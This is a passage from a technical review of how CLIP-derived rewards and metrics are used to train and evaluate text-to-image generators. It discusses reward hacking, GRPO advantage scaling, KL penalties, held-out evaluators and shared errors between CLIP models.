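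Training CLIP to resist small pixel changes does not remove its other weaknesses, and it may still give a high score to an image with a cat on the wrong side of a dog. On T2I-CompBench, images from the largest CLIP-JEM model scored higher than Stable Diffusion 2's on colour (0.57 compared with 0.51) but lower on spatial relations (0.08 compared with 0.13). Ganz and Elad attribute the poor spatial result to CLIP's known limitations.

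Changes that need no retraining protect less well. Freiberger and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors closer together. Their 25-class image had outscored 99.9% of photographs before the change and outscored 3.2% after it, but a new image optimised against the adjusted model outscored 63% of them. They also trained a detector that recognised one type of optimised image with 99% accuracy. Its training and test images were made by the same method, so it may do worse on images made by a different one.

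### What a search can and cannot show

Finding an unrecognisable image with a cosine of 0.55 proves that such an image exists, but not that any text-to-image model would produce it. Training a model only to imitate captioned pictures does not push it towards such images. When Freiberger and colleagues searched only images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can make, and did not use the gradient, the best result scored only 0.32 to 0.38 on the ten artworks. Both restrictions probably lowered the scores.

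Errors in normal output are therefore more relevant than these extreme cases when comparing generators that nobody tuned to CLIP. The extreme cases matter more when people use CLIP's gradient to make the images they score. Guidance and noise optimisation have to repeat the search for every image, whereas training the generator on the score could make the same shortcuts part of its normal output.

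## Models trained on CLIP-derived rewards

Training a generator to raise a score changes its weights, which affects every image it makes afterwards. If strong colours raise the score, the generator may start using them for any prompt, even one that wasn't in the training set.

Reward training is usually a short final stage. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained Apple's model of the same name for 600,000 steps on captioned images, 2,500 steps on a small hand-picked set, and finally 4,800 steps on a reward.

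Several common rewards are built on CLIP. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. Aesthetic Score runs a small network on CLIP's image features and doesn't use the prompt, so it can't measure how well an image matches the prompt. ImageReward also predicts human preferences, but it is built on BLIP, so a weakness found only in ImageReward is not evidence about CLIP.

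### Two ways to update the weights

One approach treats the making of an image as a single long calculation. The program generates an image, finds how each pixel affects the reward, and works backwards through the denoising steps to find how each weight affects it. If θ stands for the weights, x_t for the image with t denoising steps left, and x_0 for the finished image, the gradient of the reward r is

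$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights on that step. DRaFT and AlignProp are methods of this kind. Going back through every step takes a lot of memory, so developers often leave some out. Chen and colleagues used a method similar to DRaFT and passed gradients through only half of the 50 steps.

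Policy-gradient methods don't need the reward's gradient. The generator makes several images, a reward model scores them, and the update makes the denoising paths behind the high-scoring images more likely. This is possible because each step draws the next image at random around a predicted mean μ_θ, with variance σ_t². As Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *PRDP*, the log-probability of a whole path for prompt c is then

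$$\log \pi_\theta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The update moves the predicted means towards the images on high-scoring paths and away from those on low-scoring ones. It requires only the scores, so the reward can be almost anything, including the image's file size.

DDPO, the method behind the written-number case, works this way. It compares each image's score with the average of past scores for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares the scores of a group of images generated for the same prompt at the same time. In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied GRPO to image generators such as FLUX, which normally use no randomness after the starting noise. Both methods add noise at each step so that the generator follows different paths.

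Training on 45 animal prompts raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score on HPSv2, a CLIP-derived reward, from 0.286 to 0.340 with DDPO and to 0.347 with PRDP, the method proposed by Deng and colleagues. These scores come from the training prompts and from the same model that supplied the reward, so they don't show whether the images became more faithful.

### Training on CLIPScore itself

The October 2021 system trained on CLIPScore also showed a gain when rated by human judges and by a different scoring model. LAFITE, whose training loss also included CLIP, got a high CLIPScore, but its human ratings were not correspondingly high.

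Developers now often combine CLIPScore with another reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) used DanceGRPO to train two generators on a weighted sum of CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1. The two rewards had equal weight for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but CLIPScore had twice the weight of HPS-v2.1 for the much larger FLUX.1 Dev. The table shows the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the right objects appear with the right counts, colours and positions.

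| GenEval category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After DanceGRPO | FLUX.1 Dev | After DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Two objects | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Colours | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Position | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

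Training on the same two scores helped Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weaker generator, but harmed FLUX, the stronger one. This is likely because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often left out a requested object, and CLIP can detect such omissions. FLUX already drew most of the objects, so the remaining differences in score probably had less to do with the prompt.

The FLUX result isn't a clear case of hacking CLIPScore. HPS rose during training but CLIPScore did not rise meaningfully, so HPS may have caused most of the damage. The prompts may also have contributed, since Sun and colleagues used a public set rather than the carefully selected internal set that DanceGRPO used.

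On another benchmark, UniGenBench++, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the images, FLUX's score for writing the text that short prompts asked for fell from 37.6 to 28.2. It got worse at this even though a generator could in theory raise its CLIPScore by writing its prompt into the image.

### How tiny differences become strong training signals

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the way GRPO scales scores. For each image in a group, GRPO computes an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that image:

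$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes any information about how much the scores differ. The paper illustrates this with two groups of four CLIPScores:

| Image | Wide group | Narrow group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.366 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.367 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.369 | 1.34 |

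The narrow group has a mean of 0.3675 and a standard deviation of about 0.0011. Its best image is only 0.0015 above the mean, but dividing that by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.34. The best image in the wide group is ten times as far above its mean and gets the same advantage.

A CLIPScore difference in the third decimal place may be meaningless. The invisible brightening in Zhang and Wan's test changed scores by about 0.007 on average on the scale used here, more than twice the gap between the best and worst images in the narrow group. Such narrow groups may be common, since Sun and colleagues show examples in which CLIP and HPS both score images for the same prompt nearly equally.

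Random noise alone would mostly slow training, because its effects tend to cancel out over many groups. Reward hacking requires a consistent bias. If extra contrast always added 0.001 to the score, the division would turn that into 0.09 units of advantage in the wide group but 0.89 in the narrow one. The bias therefore has the most influence when the images are otherwise almost equally good, which may be another reason FLUX suffered more than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

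The simplest correction is to subtract the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The best images then have advantages of 0.015 and 0.0015, which keeps the tenfold difference. PRDP also preserves it, by training the generator on the difference in reward between two images, divided by the same constant for every prompt.

Sun and colleagues go further. With Δr for an image's distance from its group's mean, they use

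$$\tilde A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,\lvert\Delta r\rvert^{1+\gamma}$$

where γ is a positive number. If γ were 1, the wide group's best image would have 100 times the advantage of the narrow group's best, instead of ten times. The method, called super-linear advantage shaping, also divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates at a workable size.

FLUX scored 0.66 on GenEval before reward training, 0.54 after DanceGRPO and 0.67 with this method. The method prevented most of the damage but barely improved on the original model. Its counting score still fell from 0.74 to 0.64. On UniGenBench++'s long prompts, the original FLUX scored 69.2, DanceGRPO 65.7 and the new method 68.3. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many short prompts.

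The method gives more weight to larger score differences, on the assumption that they are more trustworthy. This is reasonable when the errors are small and random. But if the reward model scores an image far too high, the method gives that image even more weight.

### HPS compared with rewards that don't use CLIP

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the Janus-Pro generator on different rewards to find out which faults come from which reward. One copy was trained on HPS, the only CLIP-derived reward, and another on Grounding DINO, an object detector. A third was trained on ORM, a language model with image input, fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth was trained on HPS and Grounding DINO combined.

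Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score:

- With HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while the detector and ORM scores fell. The images had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. After about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 training steps, the scores began to collapse.
- With Grounding DINO or ORM, that reward rose, while human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. The images became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre.
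- With HPS and Grounding DINO together, the gains were steadier and more moderate, but the colours were still too strong.

The oversaturated colours seem to come from HPS, since they appeared in both versions that used it. Hong and colleagues also found structural errors under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head, so CLIP alone can't be at fault for these.

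The team then tested whether reward models give lower scores to images with such errors. They collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing with a sample this small. Aesthetic Score did so in 42%, which is worse than guessing. With each tie counted as half a correct answer, ImageReward reached 68% and Grounding DINO 58%, but Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

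This shows that HPS can't be relied on to remove structural errors, but it doesn't show that HPS rewards them. Hong and colleagues call the errors reward hacking, though some may be errors Janus-Pro already made that the training failed to correct.

As a remedy, they built ArtifactReward, which uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward favoured the clean image in 80% of the pairs, though this figure may be too high if any of the test images were also used to refine the question.

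The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate how well images match their prompts (consistency) and how realistic they look. Hong and colleagues tested the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B consistency | 1B realism | 7B consistency | 7B realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
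| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.647 |

Training on HPS alone improved the small model on both measures but made the large one worse. DanceGRPO's reward had similarly helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 and harmed FLUX. Results from a weak generator may therefore not reliably predict how a reward will affect a strong one.

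ArtifactReward made the images look much more realistic but barely improved their faithfulness. On the large model, it raised consistency only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original's 0.434. Adding Grounding DINO instead raised it to 0.478. These ratings come from GPT-4o, not people. GPT-4o's ratings may favor some of the same images as Qwen2.5-VL's, since both are language models that accept images.

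### A better result with HPSv2

Training on a CLIP-derived reward doesn't always make a strong model worse. Chen and colleagues trained DiT-Air on HPSv2, using the 2,000 prompts on which the model had scored lowest. They noticed that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped training early.

| Measure | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 34.2 | 34.7 |
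| PickScore | 21.5 | 22.1 |
| GenEval | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| T2I-CompBench | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| FID (lower is better) | 22.5 | 32.2 |

The rise in CLIPScore and PickScore is weak evidence of improvement, because both metrics, like HPSv2, are based on CLIP. The GenEval gain is more convincing, since GenEval checks for specific objects and attributes.

FID became much worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the kind of images the model makes and consider FID less reliable after fine-tuning. Their explanation is reasonable, but the worse FID could also reflect less varied or less realistic images.

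Chen and colleagues say their approach reduces structural artifacts and improves the match with the prompt. But the table compares the model only with its earlier version, not with a longer training run, so it can't show how much early stopping helped.

### CLIPScore as a check on other rewards

When CLIPScore isn't the reward, it can serve as a warning that optimisation has made a generator ignore its prompts. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *MIRA*. Their method adjusts the noise used in sampling, as DNO does, instead of training the generator, but the paper also reports results for three fine-tuned models.

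The clearest example uses the darkness of the image as the reward, which is measured without CLIP. For a prompt asking for a white cat, DNO produced an almost completely black image with no cat. CLIPScore can detect a failure like this because the main subject is missing. In tests with the same reward, MIRA settings that produced darker images also had lower CLIPScores.

The next table shows the results of optimizing for a high Aesthetic Score, with 45 common animals as prompts. The last column gives GPT-4o's comparison of each method's images with those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

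| Method | What it changes | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Weights | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Weights | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
| D3PO | Weights | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53% |
| DNO | Noise | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | Noise | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO had by far the highest Aesthetic Score but the lowest CLIPScore, and GPT-4o chose its images over the original model's less than half the time. For the prompt "fly", it produced an attractive picture with no fly in it. In this comparison, CLIPScore correctly ranked the most extreme case of reward hacking last.

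CLIPScore was less useful for separating the fine-tuned models. It ranked Diffusion-DPO first, DDPO second and D3PO third, while GPT-4o's preferences gave the reverse order. Adjacent models in GPT-4o's ranking differ by only one prompt in 45, which is too close to settle which order is right. Zhai and colleagues warn against reading the CLIPScores in isolation and consider win rates a more complete measure.

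The table also omits the original model's CLIPScore. DNO's 23.0 is lower than MIRA's 26.0, but without the starting value, readers can't tell how much either method changed the match with the prompt. Using CLIPScore as a warning requires scoring the original model on the same prompts.

GPT-4o's win rates aren't a pure measure of faithfulness either. Its instructions were to consider the reward and to avoid oversaturated colours and completely black images, which are typical faults of DNO. But people also preferred MIRA. In a study with 100 volunteers, who weighed both faithfulness and appearance, MIRA's images won 80% of comparisons with DNO's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 56% on the newer Stable Diffusion XL.

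A steady CLIPScore is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because the score can miss swapped colours, wrong counts and defects such as warped limbs.

CLIPScore is least useful for checking a trained model when the reward was CLIPScore, HPS or PickScore, because a visual change that exploits the reward could also raise CLIPScore. Checking with a different CLIP model helps only if its mistakes differ from the reward model's.

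### Remedies compared

Many training methods try to keep the generator close to its original version. Instead of maximising the reward alone, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,c)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_θ is the distribution of images from the generator in training and π_ref is that of the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions have moved apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deng and colleagues explain that the penalty preserves the generator's general abilities and keeps its images within the range where the reward model is accurate.

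They also show what the ideal solution looks like. Apart from a factor Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1, training multiplies the probability of each image by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the reward model wrongly scores one in a million of the original generator's images 0.05 higher than the rest, which all score the same. With β = 0.01, such images make up 0.015% of the ideal generator's output. With β = 0.005, they make up about 2%, and with β = 0.0025, 99.8%. A penalty that is slightly too weak can therefore turn a very rare error into normal output, which choosing the best of a few hundred images can't do.

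The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. DNO already had a penalty that kept the noise realistic, but Zhai and colleagues argue that even a tiny change in the noise can greatly change the image. MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. Its images stayed closer to the original model's, scoring 0.063 on a separate measure of distance, compared with 0.281 for DNO. But MIRA also gained less reward, raising the average Aesthetic Score only from 5.37 to 5.65.

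Early stopping has a similar effect, because the generator has less time to move away from its original version. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping MIRA's search earlier would also give higher CLIPScores and lower rewards. FASTER's reward-strength tests suggested the same pattern.

The table compares the remedies on measures of how well images match their prompts. "Original" means the model before reward optimisation.

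| Remedy | Reward | Measure | Original | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on image distribution (MIRA, compared with DNO) | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | not given | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Early stopping (DiT-Air) | HPSv2 | GenEval | 0.790 | not given | 0.829 |
| Super-linear advantages (FLUX) | HPS + CLIPScore | GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Adding ArtifactReward (Janus-Pro 7B) | HPS | WISE consistency | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
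| Adding Grounding DINO (Janus-Pro 7B) | HPS | WISE consistency | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.478 |

The rows use different generators and measures, so they don't support an overall ranking of the remedies. Adding Grounding DINO has the best evidence for improving faithfulness, because Hong and colleagues tested the same model with and without it, and the version with it beat the original. The improvement is also plausible because an object detector can check for things that HPS often overlooks.

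Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily help. T2I-R1 adds ORM and a question-answering model to HPS and Grounding DINO, but with the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro it reached a consistency of 0.466, slightly below the 0.478 for HPS and Grounding DINO alone.

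## When CLIP is used for both training and evaluation

CLIPScore is easiest to trust when CLIP had no part in making the images, but CLIP was involved in many of the generators discussed so far. *CREPE* (2023), a benchmark of how well image-text models handle combinations of concepts, cites six works that used CLIP as a loss function for image synthesis and two that used it as an automatic evaluation metric. CLIP can also influence a generator less directly, and the table lists the main ways, roughly from the weakest dependence to the strongest.

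| How developers use CLIP | Example | What could raise CLIPScore besides faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| To filter the training data | LAION, DataComp | The generator imitates whatever CLIP favoured in the data, such as pictures that contain their caption's words |
| To encode the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1 | The generator and the scorer overlook the same parts of the prompt |
| To choose among finished images | The original DALL-E | Some images win because CLIP scores them too high |
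| As the basis of a reward | HPS, PickScore | The generator learns visual habits that several CLIP-based models score highly |
| As the training objective itself | LAFITE | The generator learns to exploit the errors of the model that grades it |

The evidence is weakest for data filtering. Stable Diffusion's training data passed through two CLIP-based filters. LAION's makers discarded image-text pairs with low CLIP cosine similarity, and *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* lists a minimum aesthetics score of 5 among the later filters for versions 1.2 to 1.4. CLIP models trained on CLIP-filtered data are more easily misled by written words, so a generator might develop similar biases. This could be tested directly by training the same generator on filtered and unfiltered data and having people rate the results.

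For selection, human comparisons of DALL-E's images suggest that much of the gain is real. Rewards have produced both real gains and clear damage.

### The earlier case of R-precision

The same problem arose before CLIP existed. Many developers trained their generators to score well on DAMSM, which compares regions of an image with words of the caption, and then reported higher DAMSM-based R-precision for their generated images than for real ones.

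Park and colleagues found much the same pattern as in the earlier bird-colour results when they replaced DAMSM with CLIP on three other test sets. Each cell in the table below gives R-precision with DAMSM, then with CLIP, for captions whose adjective-noun combinations had appeared in training.

| Generator | Trained with DAMSM | Bird shapes | Flower colours | Flower shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
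| DM-GAN | Yes | 65.5 → 56.8 | 63.4 → 52.0 | 61.2 → 49.1 |
| ControlGAN | Yes | 56.1 → 38.1 | 49.9 → 39.3 | 56.1 → 33.2 |
| DF-GAN | No | 28.7 → 26.3 | 42.9 → 40.9 | 41.5 → 43.5 |

On flower shapes, ControlGAN scored about 15 points higher than DF-GAN when evaluated with DAMSM, but 10 points lower when evaluated with CLIP. Using the same model for training and evaluation had therefore changed the ranking as well as the scale of the scores. But DM-GAN came first under both models on every test set, so its lead wasn't entirely due to training against the metric.

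CLIP was more independent than DAMSM, but not much more accurate. Park and colleagues showed people an image from DM-GAN and two captions that differed in their adjectives, and asked which caption matched better. CLIP agreed with the human choice 52% to 65% of the time across the four test sets, and DAMSM 48% to 55%. A single person agreed with the other raters 69% to 82% of the time. CLIP clearly beat DAMSM only on flower colours. Guessing would give about 50%, so CLIP was close to useless for some of these distinctions.

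*DSE-GAN* followed the new practice in 2022, training with a loss that included DAMSM and measuring R-precision with a fine-tuned CLIP. Training and evaluation stopped using separate models once developers built CLIP into the generators.

### The recaptioning study and the shared text encoder

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* blames the CLIP text encoder inside Stable Diffusion 1 for the high R-precision of the model's images.

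The study mainly tested better training captions. The researchers fine-tuned PaLI on captions for 100 images, then used it to write new descriptions for 10 million images that had web captions. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for another 250,000 steps on the new captions. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same images with the original web captions.

| Measure | Original model | Web captions | New captions | Photographs |
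|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP R-precision | 92.78 | 91.32 | 93.80 | 83.54 |
| Requested objects detected | 80.80 | 80.85 | 86.17 | 91.19 |
| Counting error (lower is better) | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Valid images, COCO | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% | not tested |
| Valid images, DrawBench | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% | not tested |

The photographs ranked first on detected objects and counting but last on R-precision, about nine points behind the original Stable Diffusion. A text encoder shared by the generator and the scorer could cause this if it passes on too little information about part of the prompt. For "A pizza near a pineapple", the original model put the pineapple on the pizza. If the encoder captures little of the meaning of "near", the generator is less likely to separate the two, and the scorer is less likely to lower the score when they aren't separated.

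The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out others. Photographs may also score lower because they contain details that short captions leave out. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If R-precision was computed with a smaller model such as ViT-B/32, the generator and the scorer used different text encoders trained on the same data.

Another of the study's experiments partly tests whether the high scores come mainly from an exact match between the two encoders. The researchers trained different parts of the model on the new captions. R-precision was 92.76 when they trained only the image-generating network, 92.48 when they trained only the text encoder, and 93.80 when they trained both. If the match were the main source of the high scores, changing the generator's copy of the encoder should have lowered R-precision noticeably. Compared with training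 only the image-generating network, R-precision fell by just 0.3 points when they trained only the text encoder and rose by 1 point when they trained both. However, the training may have changed the encoder too little for the result to be conclusive. A better test would compare generators that differ only in their text encoder.

R-precision correctly showed an improvement but understated its size. It rose by one point, while the share of images that people accepted on COCO rose by nearly 19 points, partly because R-precision was already close to its maximum of 100. The share of images that failed the R-precision test fell by 14%, from 7.2% to 6.2%, while the share that people rejected fell by 27%.

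People also rated images from a version of the model trained for a million steps, while the automatic scores came from the 250,000-step version. The automatic metrics showed diminishing returns after 250,000 steps, so longer training probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Raters rejected images with major deformities, so some of the gain in human ratings may have come from better-formed images rather than better matches with the prompt.

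The control model's results weakly support the same conclusion. Its R-precision fell by 1.5 points while its share of valid COCO images rose by 4 points. That rise could be chance, with only 200 prompts and four images for each, and on DrawBench the share fell.

### A model of shared errors

A common remedy is to optimise with one CLIP model and grade with another. The second model is a held-out evaluator, a scoring model not used to train the image generator or to guide or select the images being graded. This removes errors specific to the first model, but not errors that both models make.

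A toy model shows the difference. Let F be an image's faithfulness, C the error that CLIP models share, and E₁ and E₂ the errors specific to each model. Then

$$\text{training score} = F + C + E_1, \qquad \text{held-out score} = F + C + E_2$$

Suppose that all four parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Someone then keeps only images whose training score is 3 above average. Because F, C and E₁ contribute equally to the variation in the training score, each is expected to be 1 above average. E₂ is independent of the selection, so it stays at its average. The expected gains are therefore:

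- 3 on the training score (F + C + E₁)
- 2 on the held-out score (F + C)
- 1 in faithfulness (F)

The held-out score shows that a third of the apparent gain was specific to the first model, but it still overstates the gain in faithfulness by a factor of two. Rescoring with more CLIP models wouldn't help, since each would also give an expected gain of 2.

If the variances of F and C are f and c, the share of the held-out gain that is real is f/(f + c). Comparing CLIP models with each other can't reveal this share, because F and C always appear together in their scores. Ratings by people can. If r_H is the correlation between a CLIP score and faithfulness on ordinary images, r_C is the correlation between two CLIP models, and both models have the same variance, then

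$$\frac{f}{f+c} = \frac{r_H^2}{r_C}$$

In the example above, r_H² is 1/3 and r_C is 2/3, which gives a share of one half. The share can be smaller. ViT-B/32 had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of imitation paintings. If another CLIP model had a correlation of 0.8 with ViT-B/32 (an invented figure), only about a fifth of a held-out gain would be real. The true share would probably be higher, because noise in human ratings lowers r_H, and the people who rated those paintings also considered style and visible defects.

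### Selection compared with gradients

In the toy model, selection raises F, C and E₁ equally because they vary equally among the candidate images. A gradient-based optimiser can go beyond those images. It changes whatever raises the score most easily, and a faint pattern in the pixels may be easier to add than a missing object.

Suppose the optimiser's total gain is still 3, but each part contributes in proportion to how easily the optimiser can change it. The table compares three cases.

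| What is easy to change | Training score | Held-out score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts equally | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The first model's own error, ten times as easily | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| That error and the shared error, ten times as easily | 3 | 1.57 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, the held-out evaluator works well, because its small gain shows that most of the improvement was false. In the last row, it is badly misleading, because the held-out score rises by more than half as much as the training score while faithfulness hardly changes.

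Text-to-3D systems are a useful test because some of them rely on CLIP alone to determine what an object should look like. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) adjusted the colours and densities of a 3D scene until its rendered views had a high CLIP similarity with a caption. Without further restrictions, this produced semi-transparent floating patches and unrealistic shapes that scored well on CLIP similarity but looked wrong to people. The textures still reflected the caption, so the increase in similarity came from some combination of faithfulness and error.

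Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, studied ways to prevent such results. At each step, their system usually made 64 copies of the rendered view with different backgrounds, colours, positions and perspectives, and CLIP scored those copies. This makes a pattern that fools CLIP only with one exact set of pixels less useful to the optimiser. They also added a second CLIP model to the objective, and report that this prevented adversarial results with larger models and made the objects sharper.

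In the toy model, optimising the average of two CLIP scores helps. If selection raises the average by 3, the expected gain in faithfulness is 1.2 instead of 1, because the two model-specific errors partly cancel. But a third CLIP model would show a gain of 2.4, still twice the real one. A CLIP model added to the objective also can no longer serve as a held-out evaluator.

### How much error CLIP models share

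Dream Fields provides an unusually direct measurement. Jain and colleagues optimised objects with each of three models and graded them with all three. The models were OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and LiT, which was trained in the same way as CLIP but on a different, larger set of 3.6 billion images. The captions came from 153 COCO photographs that mostly show a single object, and the objects were graded from a camera angle not used in optimisation. The table gives R-precision, with brackets around results where the same model optimised and graded the objects.

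| Optimised with | Graded by ViT-B/32 | Graded by ViT-B/16 | Graded by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | (86.6) | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | (93.5) | 35.6 |
| LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | (88.9) |
| COCO photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |

Objects had a higher R-precision than photographs when scored with the model used to optimise them, but a lower one than photographs when scored with any held-out model. Changing the evaluator therefore removed a large part of the inflation. For objects optimised with ViT-B/16, R-precision fell from 93.5 to 59.8 with the other OpenAI model and to 35.6 with LiT.

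The difference between 59.8 and 35.6 could be error that the OpenAI models share, or LiT could be worse at recognising rendered objects. The first explanation seems more likely, because LiT's R-precision on photographs was only 1.9 points below that of ViT-B/32. If the gap were the same on rendered objects, shared error would account for about 22 points of the 59.8. The same calculation for objects optimised with ViT-B/32 gives about 27.

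The columns, however, show no visible advantage from sharing a family. ViT-B/32 gave almost the same result for objects optimised with its OpenAI relative (59.8) and with LiT (59.5). This would fit with 22 points of shared error only if the LiT objects were much more faithful, which is possible. Jain and colleagues found that LiT produced the most detailed shapes and textures, and Lee and Chang say that results with ordinary CLIP models were "far worse". But these are visual impressions, not ratings, and the R-precision figures alone fit any shared error from none to more than 20 points.

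A held-out CLIP model can still help researchers choose between versions of one system. When Jain and colleagues added restrictions to objects optimised with ViT-B/16, the large improvements appeared in both ViT-B/32 and LiT scores, although the LiT scores were much lower. Random backgrounds raised R-precision from 23.7 to 44.1 with ViT-B/32 and from 7.6 to 26.1 with LiT. Confining the scene to a cube raised it from 52.0 to 65.4 with ViT-B/32 and from 27.8 to 38.9 with LiT.

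In a later comparison, the training and evaluation models were much less independent. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha-CLIP*, modified CLIP so that a user can mark the part of an image it should focus on. They replaced ViT-B/16 with their version in Lee and Chang's 3D system and scored the resulting objects with ViT-B/32. R-precision rose from 85.6 to 88.9, which they present as evidence that the objects improved.

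Alpha-CLIP started from CLIP's weights and kept CLIP's text encoder unchanged, and CLIP helped to select Alpha-CLIP's training data. ViT-B/32 is therefore closely related to both models being compared. Both results are well above the 77.1 that photographs received in the Dream Fields test. A high R-precision might be justified for objects without a cluttered background, but scores above those of real images were also the warning sign with DAMSM.

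The improvement is also small. The two percentages correspond to 131 and 136 successes out of 153 prompts, a difference of five. Even if those five were the only prompts whose result changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Sun, Fang and colleagues report no human ratings of the 3D objects, so the result is weak evidence that the objects were more faithful.

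### TextCraftor combines several kinds of dependence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TextCraftor*, fine-tuned the CLIP text encoder inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their rewards were Aesthetic Score, PickScore and HPSv2, all built on CLIP. They also rewarded the CLIP cosine itself in every version:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \cos\big(I(x),\, T_\varphi(p)\big)$$

Here I is CLIP's fixed image encoder, x is the generated image, p is the prompt and T_φ is the text encoder being trained. The system has CLIP-filtered training data, a CLIP text encoder, three CLIP-derived rewards and an objective that includes CLIP cosine similarity.

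Because the text encoder changes, the cosine can rise when either the image's vector or the prompt's vector moves closer to the other. Anyone who computes a CLIPScore for such a system should therefore use the original text encoder. With the fine-tuned one, the score could improve without any change in the picture.

The main results report the three models that also served as rewards. These are averages for 1,632 PartiPrompts.

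| Reward, besides the CLIP cosine | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 5.26 | 18.83 | 0.2703 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.52 | 18.96 | 0.2670 |
| PickScore | 5.27 | 19.02 | 0.2641 |
| HPSv2 | 5.45 | 18.92 | 0.2800 |
| All three | 5.88 | 19.16 | 0.2805 |

Training on PickScore lowered HPSv2 by 0.0062, about two-thirds as much as training on HPSv2 raised it. Both scores come from models fine-tuned from CLIP on human preferences, yet they can move in opposite directions, so evaluating with a CLIP-derived model can sometimes expose a problem. But training on HPSv2 raised PickScore by about half as much as training on PickScore itself. The score increases in the last row are the least informative because the system had trained on every score in the table.

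Human raters also saw an improvement. They preferred TextCraftor's images to Stable Diffusion 1.5's in 71.7% of comparisons and to those of the larger SDXL Base 0.9 in 59.7%. But a single question covered both image quality and the match with the prompt, so the answers don't show how much faithfulness improved.

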